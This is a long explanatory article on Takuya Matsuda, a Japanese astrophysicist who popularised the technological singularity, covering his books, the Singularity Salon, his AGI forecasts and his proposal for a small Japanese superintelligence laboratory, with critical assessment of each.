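# Takuya Matsuda on the singularity, artificial general intelligence and Japan

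## Who is Takuya Matsuda, and how did he bring the singularity to a Japanese public?

Takuya Matsuda (松田卓也, born 1943) is a Japanese astrophysicist, professor emeritus of Kobe University and one of Japan's best-known advocates of the technological singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and nobody can predict what follows. He began promoting the idea in his late sixties, after a career in cosmology, fluid dynamics and computer simulation. Since then he has written popular books on the singularity, lectured about it to audiences from AI researchers to advertising people, and hosted a public lecture series called the Singularity Salon. His starting point is the work of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* dated the singularity to 2045.

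### The ideas he took over

In *編集にあたって* (2015), the editor's introduction to a set of articles on the singularity, Masahiko Tsukamoto of Kobe University wrote that computers cleverer than people would take over the advance of science and technology. Many people have imagined such computers, but he thought most of them miss this consequence. Progress, which has been gradual through human history, would speed up sharply, and problems that had looked insoluble might be solved within a few years.

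Matsuda mostly uses standard terms for AI. Narrow AI, such as the Go program AlphaGo, serves a single purpose. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, can handle every kind of intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence lies far beyond any human. Matsuda (2014), in *人類とICTの未来* ("The Future of Humankind and ICT"), defined the singularity as the event or moment at which the capacity of AI exceeds that of all humans combined.

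Matsuda changed how he used the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI", which he took from the philosopher John Searle. In his sense, strong AI is conscious and weak AI is not. In a conference paper, *2045年問題* ("The 2045 Problem"), Matsuda (2014) treated the terms as other names for general and narrow AI. He also treated the Turing test, in which a judge converses with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine, as a test of consciousness. Both choices are open to objection, and Matsuda acknowledged that Searle himself doubted a machine could be conscious at all. By the time of a panel that Inoue, Saito and colleagues (2017) published as *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?*, he had separated consciousness from generality, and he stressed that even AI without consciousness could bring about a singularity and change the world. This is an improvement because his forecast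 no longer depends on whether a machine can feel anything.

Kurzweil's dates rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Under Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two. Kurzweil extends this exponential growth to technology in general, and even to the evolution of the universe. Jovan Reboredo, who taught at Singularity University, the Californian school Kurzweil co-founded, illustrated this growth for the 2017 panel. Thirty one-metre steps cover thirty metres, but if each step is twice as long as the last, thirty steps go round the Earth 26 times.

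The year 2045 comes from an estimate of computing power. In the passage that Tsukamoto quoted, Kurzweil expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the middle of the 2040s. He expects the intelligence created in one year, at a total cost of about 10¹² dollars, to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. Since 10¹² dollars buys a billion thousand-dollar machines, the figures are consistent only if one such machine matches all living human brains combined. That is also Matsuda's threshold for superintelligence. The estimate counts only calculations, so it does not show that enough calculation amounts to intelligence.

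Kurzweil's nearer date is 2029, when he expects a machine to pass the Turing test. In 2014, Matsuda relayed that date to readers as the year AI becomes conscious, adding that they need not take it too strictly.

### From cosmology to the singularity

Matsuda entered Kyoto University in 1961, studied physics, and received his doctorate there in 1970. That year he became an assistant professor in Kyoto's department of aeronautical engineering, and in 1973 an associate professor. He stayed until 1992, when he moved to Kobe University as a professor of Earth and planetary sciences, and he retired in 2006. During his career he also held visiting posts at Cardiff and at the National Astronomical Observatory of Japan, and headed the Astronomical Society of Japan.

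These details come from the biography for Matsuda's keynote at the security conference CODE BLUE, which he called *The Singularity is Near* after Kurzweil's book. He was also president of Japan Skeptics at the time, and listed his interests as including the criticism of pseudoscience, the theory of presentations, and aikido. It is unexpected for a president of Japan Skeptics to champion Kurzweil, whose predictions include human immortality and a universe that becomes conscious. Fumi Nitō of the advertising company Dentsu, who moderated the 2017 panel, admitted that those claims had put him off when he first encountered them.

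The turn looks less abrupt beside Matsuda's earlier books, which had already treated intelligence as a matter for cosmology and the fate of civilisation as an open question. One was a paperback on cosmology with a subtitle that lists intelligence alongside the universe and black holes. Another dealt with the anthropic principle, the idea that what we observe of the universe must be compatible with the existence of observers. Its subtitle is the question of whether humanity is the centre of the universe. University Journal, a paper for high schools and preparatory schools, also lists a study of positive and negative utopias and the human future.

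Both interests appear in Matsuda's *技術的特異点* ("The Technological Singularity"), a two-page article he wrote for Osaka's science museum in July 2012. He opened with population and resources, writing that there would be nine or ten billion people by mid-century and that the Earth could not support China and India at Japanese or European standards of living. He then presented Kurzweil's extremely optimistic technological answer. Kurzweil predicted that biotechnology would conquer most diseases and that molecule-sized robots in the bloodstream would connect brains to outside computers, until the amplified human mind was more than a trillion times as powerful as all of present humanity. Matsuda attributed nearly all of this to Kurzweil and vouched for little of it himself.

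One of his two charts plots the intervals between major events in the history of the universe and of humankind. He noted that if the line is extended, innovations arrive minutes or seconds apart by the middle of the century. The chart is weak evidence for a date because somebody picked the milestones with hindsight, but he did not object to it in the article. The last part of the article is about American drones, which people still piloted at the time, and research into drones that would refuel themselves, stay up for months on nuclear power and decide for themselves when to fire. He called this a dangerous sign and left open whether the optimists or the makers of *The Terminator* were right about the future.

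### The first book

A few months later he published a book on the subject, *2045年問題: コンピュータが人類を超える日* ("The 2045 Problem: The Day Computers Surpass Humankind"), a 223-page pocket paperback from Kosaido. It came out in January 2013, according to the National Diet Library, and both Matsuda's own citation and the profile for the 2017 panel also give 2013. A 2015 report in Dentsu's trade paper gives 2012, possibly because copies were on sale before the date printed in them.

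The library of Japan's National Institute for Fusion Science (NIFS) lists all the headings in the book's seven chapters. Matsuda's 2014 paper of the same title summarizes much of the book's reasoning.

He opens with films, using HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to illustrate strong AI, *The Terminator* a revolt of the machines, *Ghost in the Shell* artificial bodies, and *The Matrix* life inside a simulation. He introduces the law of accelerating returns among these examples and ends the first chapter with the accelerating evolution of the universe.

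The second chapter is about supercomputers, a subject he knows well. He explains what a program is, how digital calculation differs from analogue, why weather forecasting and astrophysics need so much speed, and how vague the results of a simulation can be. He ends by claiming that processing speed has grown ten-million-fold in twenty years. That is faster than Moore's law, since doubling every year would give only about a million-fold increase. Supercomputers can improve faster than the law predicts because their builders add more chips as well as better ones.

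Chapter three is about the connection between computer and body: input by gesture, by silent movements of the lips, by thought and facial expression, displays on the retina, the direct reading of brainwaves. Matsuda tried out speech input for himself and compared it with typing. What he was after becomes clear in the 2014 paper, where he calls it intelligence amplification, the raising of human intelligence by joining people to computers. Computers calculate and remember far better than people do. People, he thought then, were better at recognising patterns and at intuitive inference, so a combination of the two would beat either alone, and he gave the example of chess, where he understood the strongest player to be a team of human and machine. (He also noticed that the text scrolling across the Terminator's field of vision is assembly code for the 6502, an 8-bit processor. He evidently enjoyed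 himself with this material.)

In the fourth chapter he asks whether a conscious computer will be born. He describes two large attempts to imitate the brain, the American SyNAPSE programme and the European Human Brain Project, and discusses how anyone could check that a machine was conscious. He argues that an AI needs a body and an education. HAL began with no knowledge, like a baby, and learned from teachers, and a real machine could do the same in a robot's body or a virtual one. He thinks the machine would learn the same facts whoever built it, but would get its taste, feelings and moral values from the people who raised it, because these have no absolute standard. He later based part of his case for a Japanese AI on this idea.

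The fifth chapter, on the world after the singularity, is the strangest. Its headings run from J. D. Bernal, the British scientist whom Matsuda presents as a pioneer of futurology, through mind uploading and the awakening of the universe, to a "cheerful bedridden life". In the paper, Matsuda conceded that if the singularity is by definition the end of prediction, anything said about the time after it is guesswork. He still speculated about it, drawing on Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher who expects a godlike machine a trillion trillion times as intelligent as a human. De Garis thinks such a machine would destroy humanity and might go on to create a new universe. Matsuda, a cosmologist, added that creating a universe is possible in principle, given enough energy, since on some theories our own arose from a vacuum fluctuation.

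The sixth chapter is about the jobs that computers will take, from securities trading to call centres. In the seventh and last, Matsuda says the real purpose of developing AI is to rescue an industrial civilisation that he expected to collapse.

Kurzweil's book was already available in Japanese when Matsuda's came out, so Matsuda was not introducing an unknown author. But the translators had titled it "The Birth of the Post-Human", without the word singularity. Matsuda's title combined a year with the word "problem", as in the "2000 problem", the Japanese name for the millennium bug. The phrase caught on. In *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (Dentsu-ho, 2015), Nitō, the later moderator, credited Matsuda with opening serious discussion of the singularity in popular books and spreading the term "2045 problem", though Nitō was by then promoting the subject himself. In October 2014, almost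 two years after Matsuda's book came out, Tsukamoto wrote that the idea was still not well known in Japan and that the Hollywood film *Transcendence* had made it only slightly better known.

### The Singularity Salon

According to the 2017 profile, Matsuda began the salon in 2015. Its stated aim was to bring about the singularity from Japan. It held numbered public lectures with invited speakers about once a month, with the eleventh before the end of the first year and the fifteenth by the following April.

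WirelessWire News, a technology site, reported on several of them. In late 2015 Satoshi Kurihara of the University of Electro-Communications spoke about the acceleration of AI research and how to design a conversational AI that falls into step with its partner, like two people who understand each other without words. Koichi Takahashi of the research institute RIKEN drew on computing, robotics and biology to discuss what it would take to reinvent humankind. The site's headline was that Japan also needed to train people who understood the whole brain architecture, a Japanese programme to build AGI from machine-learning modules arranged like the regions of the brain. In the spring of 2016 Tatsuya Mima of Ritsumeikan University discussed intelligence amplification from a clinical perspective, covering medical treatment of the brain, its enhancement in healthy people, and the ethics of both. The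 question in the headline was how far anyone should be allowed to go. Matsuda evidently gave a platform to people outside AI development as well as those working on it.

Matsuda is vice-president of the NPO Einstein (あいんしゅたいん), a non-profit organisation in Kyoto. After retiring, he gave it as his affiliation on both of his 2014 articles. His profiles list this role separately from the salon, which they describe as his own undertaking.

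It is harder to tell what the second name refers to. Matsuda told University Journal that he hosted a group for talking about the singularity, to start a technological revolution from Japan by bringing together the country's "petit geniuses". He did not mention the salon. The interview seems to date from 2015, because he says a Japanese designer's computers took the top three places that year in a ranking by performance per watt. If so, the group and the salon existed in the same year with the same host and aim, and were probably either one activity under two names or an informal circle and its public counterpart.

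### A public by 2015

In January of that year, the Information Processing Society of Japan, the country's main association for computing, opened its magazine with a special feature titled "The Future of Humankind and ICT: 30 Years until the Singularity?" Tsukamoto, who edited the feature, argued that such a large event, which might happen within most of his readers' lifetimes, deserved far more debate than Japan was giving it. The first article was Matsuda's review of the singularity and superintelligence, covering both wonders and threats. Thirteen people besides Tsukamoto contributed, according to *人工知能の近未来* ("The Near Future of AI"), from the think tank NIRA, which listed the feature as reading recommended by Tsukamoto.

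Not all of them agreed. In *シンギュラリティ* (2015), a short piece subtitled "not budging an inch", one contributor denied that humans were in a losing battle. Machines excel at calculation on a single scale of value, the contributor argued, and one party can beat another or take something from it only on such a scale. Sensation and meaning have no common scale. When two people taste the same grilled fish, their experiences differ and neither is better. This is an elegant answer to the fear of being outclassed, but it doesn't address the worry of a clerk who expects to lose a job to software.

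On 29 September 2015, the Japanese edition of the magazine *WIRED* held a "Singularity Summit" at Toranomon Hills in Tokyo. Dentsu-ho reported that the salon had inspired the event. Tickets sold out quickly, and the organisers had to add a second room at short notice. More than 600 people came, the most that *WIRED* Japan had ever drawn. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry officially supported the summit. Matsuda spoke on the path to the singularity, and Hiroshi Yamakawa presented the whole brain architecture. Ben Goertzel, a leading figure in AGI research, said that the median expert forecast was 2040 for AGI and 2060 for superintelligence.

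Six hundred people is a small audience in a country of well over a hundred million. Since Tsukamoto's complaint the previous autumn, however, the audience had come to include a ministry, a professional society and the advertising industry. *WIRED Hosts "Singularity Summit" to Explore AI and Humanity's Future* (2015), an article in the industry's trade paper, introduced readers to Kurzweil and the year 2045.

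It is unclear how long the salon kept up its early pace, but Matsuda continued to speak publicly. On 29 October 2025, by then in his eighties, he gave a seminar at a research institute of Tohoku University. The title of the announcement, *Just 5 Years Left Before Human history's Turning Point!?* (2025), implies a date of about 2030, much earlier than the one he had made famous.

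## When did he expect AGI and superintelligence, and how did he think they would be built?

Matsuda took most of his dates from Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. In 2015 he added his own suggestion that a singularity might start in Japan during the 2020s. By then he had also settled on an approach in which researchers would copy the workings of the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain that handles perception, language and reasoning, and run the copy on a very large Japanese computer.

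### The dates

In his 2012 museum article, Matsuda wrote that Kurzweil expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the middle of the 2020s. This is probably a slip, since Kurzweil's date is 2029, which Matsuda gave correctly two years later. Matsuda offered no date of his own. His examples of the state of the art were IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz champion Watson and Apple's voice assistant Siri, all narrow systems.

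The 2014 conference paper follows Kurzweil in dividing the future at 2029 and 2045, but it contains one forecast of Matsuda's own. In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with Samantha, an AI that exists only as a voice. She learns his character by talking with him and behaves as if she were conscious. Matsuda thought this much would be quite possible from around 2029, about fifteen years after the paper. His forecast is about behaviour, so it is much easier to check than Kurzweil's claim that the machine would really be conscious.

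In the Japanese abstract of his magazine article that December, Matsuda wrote that many people put the singularity at around 2045. The English version has "many researchers" instead, which is harder to defend. At the Tokyo summit the following September, Ben Goertzel quoted expert medians of 2040 and 2060, eleven and fifteen years later than Matsuda's dates. Dentsu-ho reported that Goertzel doubted the step from AGI to superintelligence would take twenty years, and that he cared less about the exact years than that experts were now discussing them at all.

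Matsuda presented 2029 and 2045 at that summit too. A month later, in the abstract of his CODE BLUE keynote, he raised the possibility of a singularity from Japan in the 2020s, "much earlier than the year 2045". This is difficult to reconcile with the other dates, because if AI reaches the human level in 2029, a singularity in the 2020s leaves almost no time between matching one person and surpassing everybody. But he was offering a possibility for discussion and tied it to a roadmap for developing superintelligence in Japan, so it seems more like a target than a prediction.

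Matsuda sounded more cautious on the 2017 panel. He said AGI was extremely difficult and would require someone to work out the algorithm of the cerebral cortex. He didn't say in his opening talk what year he expected it. The economist Tomohiro Inoue, who spoke after him, expected the age of general AI to begin around 2030.

Matsuda's most recent forecast with a date comes from the title of his 2025 Tohoku University seminar, which implies a turning point around 2030. The turning point could mean either AGI or the singularity. If it means AGI, he has moved only a year from the date he took from Kurzweil, but if it means the singularity, he has brought it forward by about fifteen years.

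### One human, or 1 H

Matsuda expresses the same forecasts in a unit called H, the intelligence of one human being. He expects a machine of 1 H in 2029 and one of 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ H in 2045. The 2045 figure is roughly the number of people on Earth, which fits his definition of superintelligence.

Matsuda's forecast implies a growth rate between the two dates, though he does not include it in the forecast. Growing by a factor of 10⁹ takes about 30 doublings, and a factor of 10¹⁰ takes about 33, so machine intelligence would have to double every 5.8 to 6.4 months over the 16 years. In 2012 he gave the doubling time in Moore's law as one to two years. If a machine started at 1 H in 2029 and doubled every year, it would reach about 65,000 H in 2045, about 1/15,000 of his lower figure, and 10⁹ H in 2059. If it doubled every two years, it would reach only 256 H in 2045 and would not reach 10⁹ H until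 nearly 2090.

So Moore's law alone does not account for the growth Matsuda expects between his first date and his second. Most of it would have to come from far more chips, better programs, or AI that improves AI. All of these are possible, and Kurzweil's wider law of accelerating returns allows for growth beyond that of chips. But they are separate assumptions, and the chip industry's long record is not evidence for them.

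Nakashima and Tsuda (2025), in *AIシステムの進化速度は指数関数を超えている* ("AI Systems Are Evolving Faster than Exponentially"), make the usual objection to Kurzweil's extrapolation from hardware, which is that it leaves out software. Suppose engineers fit N times as many components on a chip of the same size. The chip can then hold a program N times as large, which can deal with more than N times as much information. If the parts of the computation communicate only with their neighbours, signals also travel shorter distances, and the speed rises by the square root of N. If signals must cross the whole chip, the speed doesn't rise. Nakashima and Tsuda place the graphics processors that run today's language models in the first case, where communication is local. They conclude that progress is the exponential of an exponential, rather than the simple exponential Kurzweil describes.

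That would more than make up Matsuda's shortfall. However, the argument is only about how large a program a chip can hold and how fast it can run. Somebody still has to write or train a good program, which a bigger chip does not guarantee.

Hideyuki Tokuda, a computer scientist at Keio University, raised a different doubt in *シンギュラリティをめぐる論点* ("Points of Debate on the Singularity", 2015). He accepted that technology might grow exponentially but doubted that institutions would keep pace. For example, a robot on a Japanese public road had to carry brake lights and indicators so that it counted as a vehicle. Tokuda had interviewed Kurzweil for the broadcaster NHK and found him entirely sure that progress would not slow down. When Tokuda asked for an inscription, Kurzweil wrote "Accelerating". Tokuda also remarked that Kurzweil persuades people visually, with a logarithmic chart that runs from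 the evolution of life to the computer and seems to head straight for the singularity. Matsuda had reprinted a similar chart in 2012.

Tokuda distinguished forecasting, which extends past trends, from backcasting, which describes a desirable future and then works out what must happen to reach it. He considered Kurzweil a pure forecaster. Matsuda's Japanese singularity in the 2020s looks more like backcasting, and reaching a goal of that kind depends on the projects that are supposed to deliver it.

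Tokuda, like Nakashima and Tsuda, criticizes Kurzweil. Tokuda's argument applies to Matsuda only where Matsuda relied on Kurzweil's curve. It is also more relevant to how soon society would change than to when a laboratory could build the machine.

### The neocortex as a model

Matsuda distinguished biological, mathematical and engineering paths to AGI. Broadly, these mean imitating the brain, deriving intelligence from a formal theory, and combining whatever techniques work. He favoured the biological path, with a focus on the neocortex. The brain is the only general intelligence known to work, so anyone who copies it at least knows that a solution exists.

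Part of the attraction was hierarchical temporal memory, a theory of the neocortex by Jeff Hawkins, the American engineer who developed the PalmPilot. The neocortex looks much the same in areas for sight, hearing and language, so Hawkins concludes that all of it runs one basic procedure. Each region learns which patterns tend to follow which, and constantly predicts its next input. When its predictions hold, it passes a summary of the sequence to the region above, which learns slower and more abstract sequences. When they fail, it passes the unexpected input upward. If this is right, researchers need to discover the procedure only once and can then repeat it as often as their hardware allows.

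Matsuda called this a master algorithm, a single method able to learn anything. He said at the summit that he wanted young Japanese people to write it.

Yuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology was already trying to do this. Dentsu-ho reported that he described the brain as a very ordinary information-processing device and the cortex as a network of only about fifty regions. He hypothesized that the cortex is one huge Bayesian network, a system that infers the probable causes of its sensory input. He also thought it shares its structure with deep learning, in which many-layered networks learn the features of data automatically. He had written an algorithm called BESOM based on this hypothesis. The two remaining obstacles, he said, were working out the brain's algorithms and reducing the computation they require.

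In the summer of 2013, Ichisugi, Hiroshi Yamakawa and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo began discussing whether brain-like AI had become feasible, and at the end of the year they started the study group on whole brain architecture. Their plan has a separate module for each region of the brain, so it depends less on a single discovery than the search for a master algorithm does. Because the brain's layout determines how the modules fit together, different teams can work on different parts. The plan also covers more than the neocortex, which matters because people rely on other parts of the brain to form memories and choose actions.

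Computers had long been bad at things small children do easily, such as recognising objects and moving about, even though they were good at things adults find hard, such as calculation. This is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Yamakawa explained that the time seemed right because deep learning had begun to give machines the abilities of small children. He therefore expected research to follow the order of human development, from the senses and movement to language and then full adult ability.

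Matsuda also wanted to give an AI a body and an upbringing, which he hoped would make its intelligence resemble ours. He does not seem to have considered that a robot in the real world can't grow up much faster than events there allow, however fast its processor is. A simulated childhood could run faster, but someone would have to build a simulation rich enough to learn from.

### Saito's machine

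For the hardware, Matsuda looked to Motoaki Saito, the head of the supercomputer company PEZY Computing (not the Kazunori Saito of the 2017 panel). Saito began his career as a radiologist and had developed hardware for twenty years. Matsuda told the summit that PEZY had built one supercomputer in seven months and a second in four. With enough money, he said, it could build an exascale machine, which performs 10¹⁸ calculations per second, by 2020. That is a hundred times the speed of the K computer, then Japan's best-known supercomputer. An essay from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) repeated the target and noted that K had taken more than five years and over 100 billion yen. The hope had some basis, since PEZY had also taken first places in the efficiency ranking.

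The planned brain-like chip was much more ambitious. It was to have 10¹¹ cores and 10¹⁴ connections, about as many as the brain has neurons and synapses. By Matsuda's argument, those numbers would make it 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ times as capable as a human brain.

Since the number of parts is the same, the advantage must come mostly from speed. A chip can run through a billion cycles per second. If a neuron fires a hundred times per second, the chip is 10⁷ times faster, and if it fires once per second, 10⁹ times. This reconstruction roughly accounts for the range, but Matsuda may have reasoned differently. Saito's figures for size also suggest that the advantage comes mostly from speed. He claimed that the neurons and synapses of one person would fit into 800 cubic centimetres, while Dentsu-ho described his goal as the equivalent of 7.3 billion brains in six litres. Six litres has room for seven or eight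 of the smaller units, so each would have to do the work of about a billion brains. The world's population in 2015 was about 7.3 billion, which suggests that somebody chose the number to match humanity rather than deriving it from engineering.

The comparison holds only if a core is as good as a neuron. Neurons are complicated cells that respond to chemistry as well as to electrical signals, and a core small enough to fit in such numbers would be very simple. The comparison also requires speed to count as intelligence. A beginner at Go with a billion times as long to think would probably play better, but the extra time would not help someone who didn't know the rules. Most importantly, the comparison requires knowing how to set the 10¹⁴ connections. What a person has learned lies largely in the strengths of the brain's connections. A chip with the right number of connections but no method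 of setting them has no intelligence, so the hardware argument depends on the master algorithm that nobody had found.

As evidence for accelerating progress, Saito said that performance had grown a trillion-fold between Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 and 2011, and would have grown 1,126 trillion-fold by 2021. These are exactly the figures that doubling every year for forty and fifty years would produce. He was apparently restating the law, so the figures can't serve as independent evidence for it.

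In November 2017 PEZY's Gyoukou ranked fourth among the world's supercomputers at about 19 petaflops, almost twice the speed of K and about a fiftieth of the one-exaflop target. The next month Tokyo prosecutors arrested Saito on suspicion of fraudulently obtaining subsidies from NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial technology, and later prosecuted him. The case removed the person Matsuda's hardware plan depended on, but it does not settle whether Saito's designs would have worked. PEZY continued to design processors.

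Japan's fastest computer in 2020 was Fugaku, built by the research institute RIKEN and Fujitsu, at a little under half an exaflop. The American machine Frontier passed one exaflop in 2022. Saito's date for exascale computing was therefore only about two years too early, although others built the machine that reached it. Nobody has built his chip with 10¹¹ cores. Frontier is also a fair test of the hardware argument. Kurzweil estimated that 10²⁶ calculations per second equal all of humanity, which gives Frontier the raw capacity of nearly a hundred people. It is very useful for science, but nobody would call it an intelligence of 100 H.

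### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Large language models arrived by a different route, which in Matsuda's terms was mostly the engineering path. Their designers did not first work out how the neocortex functions. The models learn by predicting the next fragment of text in enormous collections of writing, and further training then shapes how they answer. They did not learn through a body as a child does.

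His expectations were still partly right. The networks descend from simplified models of neurons, and prediction is also central to Hawkins's theory. One general method of learning has worked for text, images and computer code, which is not far from a master algorithm. Computing power also mattered enormously, though it was used to train on more data rather than to match the brain part for part. Yamakawa's order of development was less accurate, since language models became good at adult examination questions and programming while robots still struggled with children's physical skills.

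The experts around Matsuda expected progress on language to take longer than it did. Inoue told the 2017 panel that understanding the meaning of words was the biggest hurdle to general AI and that people expected a solution by 2025. In slides on the finance ministry's website, the AI researcher Shota Imai listed a similar forecast by his teacher and judged that ChatGPT had nearly fulfilled it in 2022. He also listed Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who said in 2014 that AI able to understand the content of images was at least twenty years away. Imai dated the first partial success to 2015. He concluded that AI researchers' forecasts are unreliable. All his examples are of people who underestimated progress, so they favour Matsuda's early dates over the expert median of 2040, but they are selected examples and can't show that another early forecast will be right.

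Matsuda's forecast about *Her* has come true ahead of time. Voice assistants that adapt to their users and talk as if they had feelings are now ordinary products, and some people fall in love with them. His date for AGI, 2029, is still three years away and looks far more reasonable than it did in 2014. Slides from 2026 on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put general AI at around 2030 and superintelligence in the 2030s, with question marks after the dates. The superintelligence date is earlier than Matsuda's 2045, which once seemed extravagant.

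Of Matsuda's predictions, a Japanese singularity in the 2020s has fared worst. The decade is not over, but PEZY did not produce the exascale machine the prediction relied on, and the leading AI models did not come from whole brain architecture.

Some people think the singularity has already happened. van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had declared its arrival, and that two South African experts agreed on the test for it but disagreed on whether AI had met it. By Matsuda's definition it has not happened, because no AI yet does the intellectual work of all humanity combined. His unit does not make the question easier to decide, because today's models far surpass most people at some tasks but fail at others that a child can do, and there is no agreed way to convert such mixed abilities into a number of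 H. The lack of a common scale was also a problem in the 2015 essay *シンギュラリティ*, which used the example of two people tasting the same fish to discuss the singularity in general.

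## Why did he want Japan to build superintelligence first, and what was his plan?

Matsuda's second book on the singularity, published in January 2016, expressed his hopes for Japan in its title, *人類を超えるAIは日本から生まれる* ("AI That Surpasses Humanity Will Be Born in Japan") (Matsuda, 2016). His talks and articles of the previous two years were much gloomier than this confident title. He thought Japan was on course to lose badly, but he had worked out a cheap plan by which a few dozen people might still win.

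### Why it would matter who got there first

His main argument is historical. He told University Journal that civilisation consists of matter, energy and information. In ancient and medieval times, societies with more material goods were stronger. The Industrial Revolution, 250 years ago, was a revolution in energy, and the countries that succeeded in it became today's developed countries. He expected a second industrial revolution to divide countries again, with those that missed it becoming developing countries.

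Masayuki Hiroguchi of Ricoh Japan, who cited Matsuda's first book, made the same case to computer scientists. Hiroguchi (2015) wrote in *シンギュラリティのもたらすビジネスインパクト* ("The Business Impact of the Singularity") that Britain overtook India in the Industrial Revolution and that India has trailed for nearly 300 years. He called the singularity humanity's last revolution, so a country that lost this race would never get another chance.

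Japan is the obvious counterexample. It began to industrialise in earnest only after 1868, about a century after Britain, by buying foreign machines and hiring foreign engineers, and it still became rich. India was under British rule for much of the same period, so its history reflects conquest at least as much as a missed technology. Matsuda could answer that Japan had decades to catch up, and that a self-improving machine would not give anyone that long. But his argument would then require that the singularity be fast and that the leader keep the method to itself.

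He assumed there would be a monopoly. On the 2017 panel that Inoue and colleagues published, he said that the nation that monopolised the master algorithm would gain hegemony in politics, economics and military affairs. He thought the leading company would probably be worth more than 100 trillion yen. That figure was too low, since Apple passed it in 2018 without any general AI. The monopoly has not appeared. Several American companies sell models of roughly comparable ability, and Chinese developers are some months behind them.

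Tomohiro Inoue gave the panel an economist's version, which he called the Second Great Divergence, after the first one during the Industrial Revolution. In his model of today's economy, every country's growth settles at around 2 per cent a year, but in his model of a "pure mechanised economy", growth speeds up every year even if technology improves at a constant rate. Suppose, for illustration, that one country grows at 2 per cent a year, while another starts at 2 per cent and gains half a percentage point every year. After thirty years the first economy is 1.8 times its old size and the second is nearly fourteen times. Any steady gain in the growth rate would eventually produce a similar gap.

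However, a country gets this growth by using the machines, whoever invented them. Inoue's model therefore supports adopting AI quickly but gives little reason to build it first. The same applies to Matsuda's point that an ageing Japan needs the productivity. More than a quarter of Japanese people were already 65 or over in 2015, and the working-age population had been shrinking for twenty years. But Japan could meet this need with machines developed abroad, for example by leasing care-home robots from California.

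Matsuda also compared Japan's position with China's after it abandoned its fleets. In the early fifteenth century, Chinese ships sailed as far as East Africa in fleets larger than any in Europe. Then the Ming court ended the voyages, and Europeans with smaller ships later took over the sea routes. This comparison fits Matsuda's case better than the Industrial Revolution does, because China already had the technology and lost its lead by choosing to stop, though it is less clear that Japan had a lead to abandon in 2015.

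### Whose values the machine would have

The argument that does support a separate Japanese effort is in his 2014 conference paper, whose English title is *The year 2045, when computers will surpass humankind*. He had already written in his first book that an AI gets its values from the people who raise it, and in the paper he applied this idea to nations. An AI educated by Westerners would have Christian values, he wrote, and one educated by Chinese people would think of China as the centre of the world. Either would put Japan at a disadvantage. He concluded that Japan "might" need a strong AI of its own with *Yamato-damashii*, the "Japanese spirit", and that Japan's AI researchers therefore had an important job.

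Later evidence supports the premise. In 2023 the psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared a language model's answers to survey questions with those of people around the world. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less the model's answers resembled those of its people. The model learned from mostly English text, and an American company decided which answers to reward.

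The conclusion is more doubtful, because Matsuda wrote in the same passage that values differ between individuals as well as nations, so there is no single set of "Japanese values" for a machine to learn. Wartime governments used the phrase *Yamato-damashii* to demand sacrifice, and many Japanese people would not want a superintelligence to have that spirit. His plan makes the problem worse, since a laboratory of thirty people would pass on only its members' values. The argument also does not require Japan to be first, unless the first superintelligence would prevent any others. If several can exist, Japan needs one it can trust, which it could train later or adapt from a foreign one.

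### A hundred to one

At the 2015 summit, Matsuda said that research investment in the United States, Europe and Japan stood at 100:10:1. Dentsu-ho quoted him as saying that if this continued, "Japan's defeat is certain". In the University Journal interview, the ratio is 1000:100:1 for large American companies, Western governments and Japan.

The two ratios appear to come from the same figures. Matsuda put the yearly spending of Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and similar companies at about 1 trillion yen. Japan's figure must be 1 billion yen, which gives 1000 to 1. (The English version of the interview has 10 billion, apparently because the software translated the Japanese unit for 100 million as "billion".) He added that the education ministry had just applied for 10 billion, which would still leave Japan behind by 100 to 1. The ratio he gave at the summit therefore seems to include money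 the ministry had requested but not yet received.

The 1000:100:1 ratio overstates spending by Western governments, which would have had to be 100 billion yen a year. The European Human Brain Project was to cost 160 billion over ten years, or 16 billion a year. The American BRAIN Initiative, the other programme Matsuda named, would have had to supply the remaining 84 billion, which was several times its budget. If the ministry got its 10 billion, Western governments would be spending only a few times as much as Japan. Both programmes are also brain research, and count as spending on superintelligence only if you expect it to come from studying the brain.

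His real worry was the gap with American companies, but he compared their spending with the Japanese state's and left out Japanese companies. Toyota alone announced in November 2015 that it would spend a billion dollars over five years on an AI research institute, about 24 billion yen a year. But Toyota put the institute in California, which somewhat supports Matsuda's complaint.

Others in Japan shared Matsuda's alarm. Hiroshi Yamakawa of the whole brain architecture project told Dentsu-ho that Japan absolutely had to avoid being left behind. He gave the example of robot control, where Japanese engineers were good at writing programs by hand. Once robots learned from data, he said, competitors would quickly overtake Japan, and it would be unable to catch up.

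### Thirty people and a computer

In 2015, Matsuda spoke at CODE BLUE about raising the singularity from Japan. In his roadmap from that year, he proposed a small independent laboratory instead of trying to match American spending. It would have 10 to 30 "petit geniuses", each costing 30 million yen a year for 15 years. Ten people would cost 4.5 billion yen and thirty would cost 13.5 billion. Matsuda compared this with the price of one F-35 fighter, 14 billion yen. An exascale computer, to be built by Motoaki Saito, would add 25 billion, bringing the total to between 29.5 and 38.5 billion yen, or the price of two to three fighters.

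The staff would cost at most 900 million yen a year, less than the 1 billion he believed Japan was already spending. He evidently thought the money was going to the wrong people. In 2017 he spoke of "Brain Capitalism", in which companies compete for exceptional minds, and gave the example of Google paying 50 billion yen for DeepMind to get its founder, Demis Hassabis. The petit geniuses would cost less. University Journal's English text garbles his estimate of their number, but the most likely reading is one Japanese person in ten thousand, or roughly 10,000 people. The laboratory would need at most thirty of them, and the salon was one place to find them.

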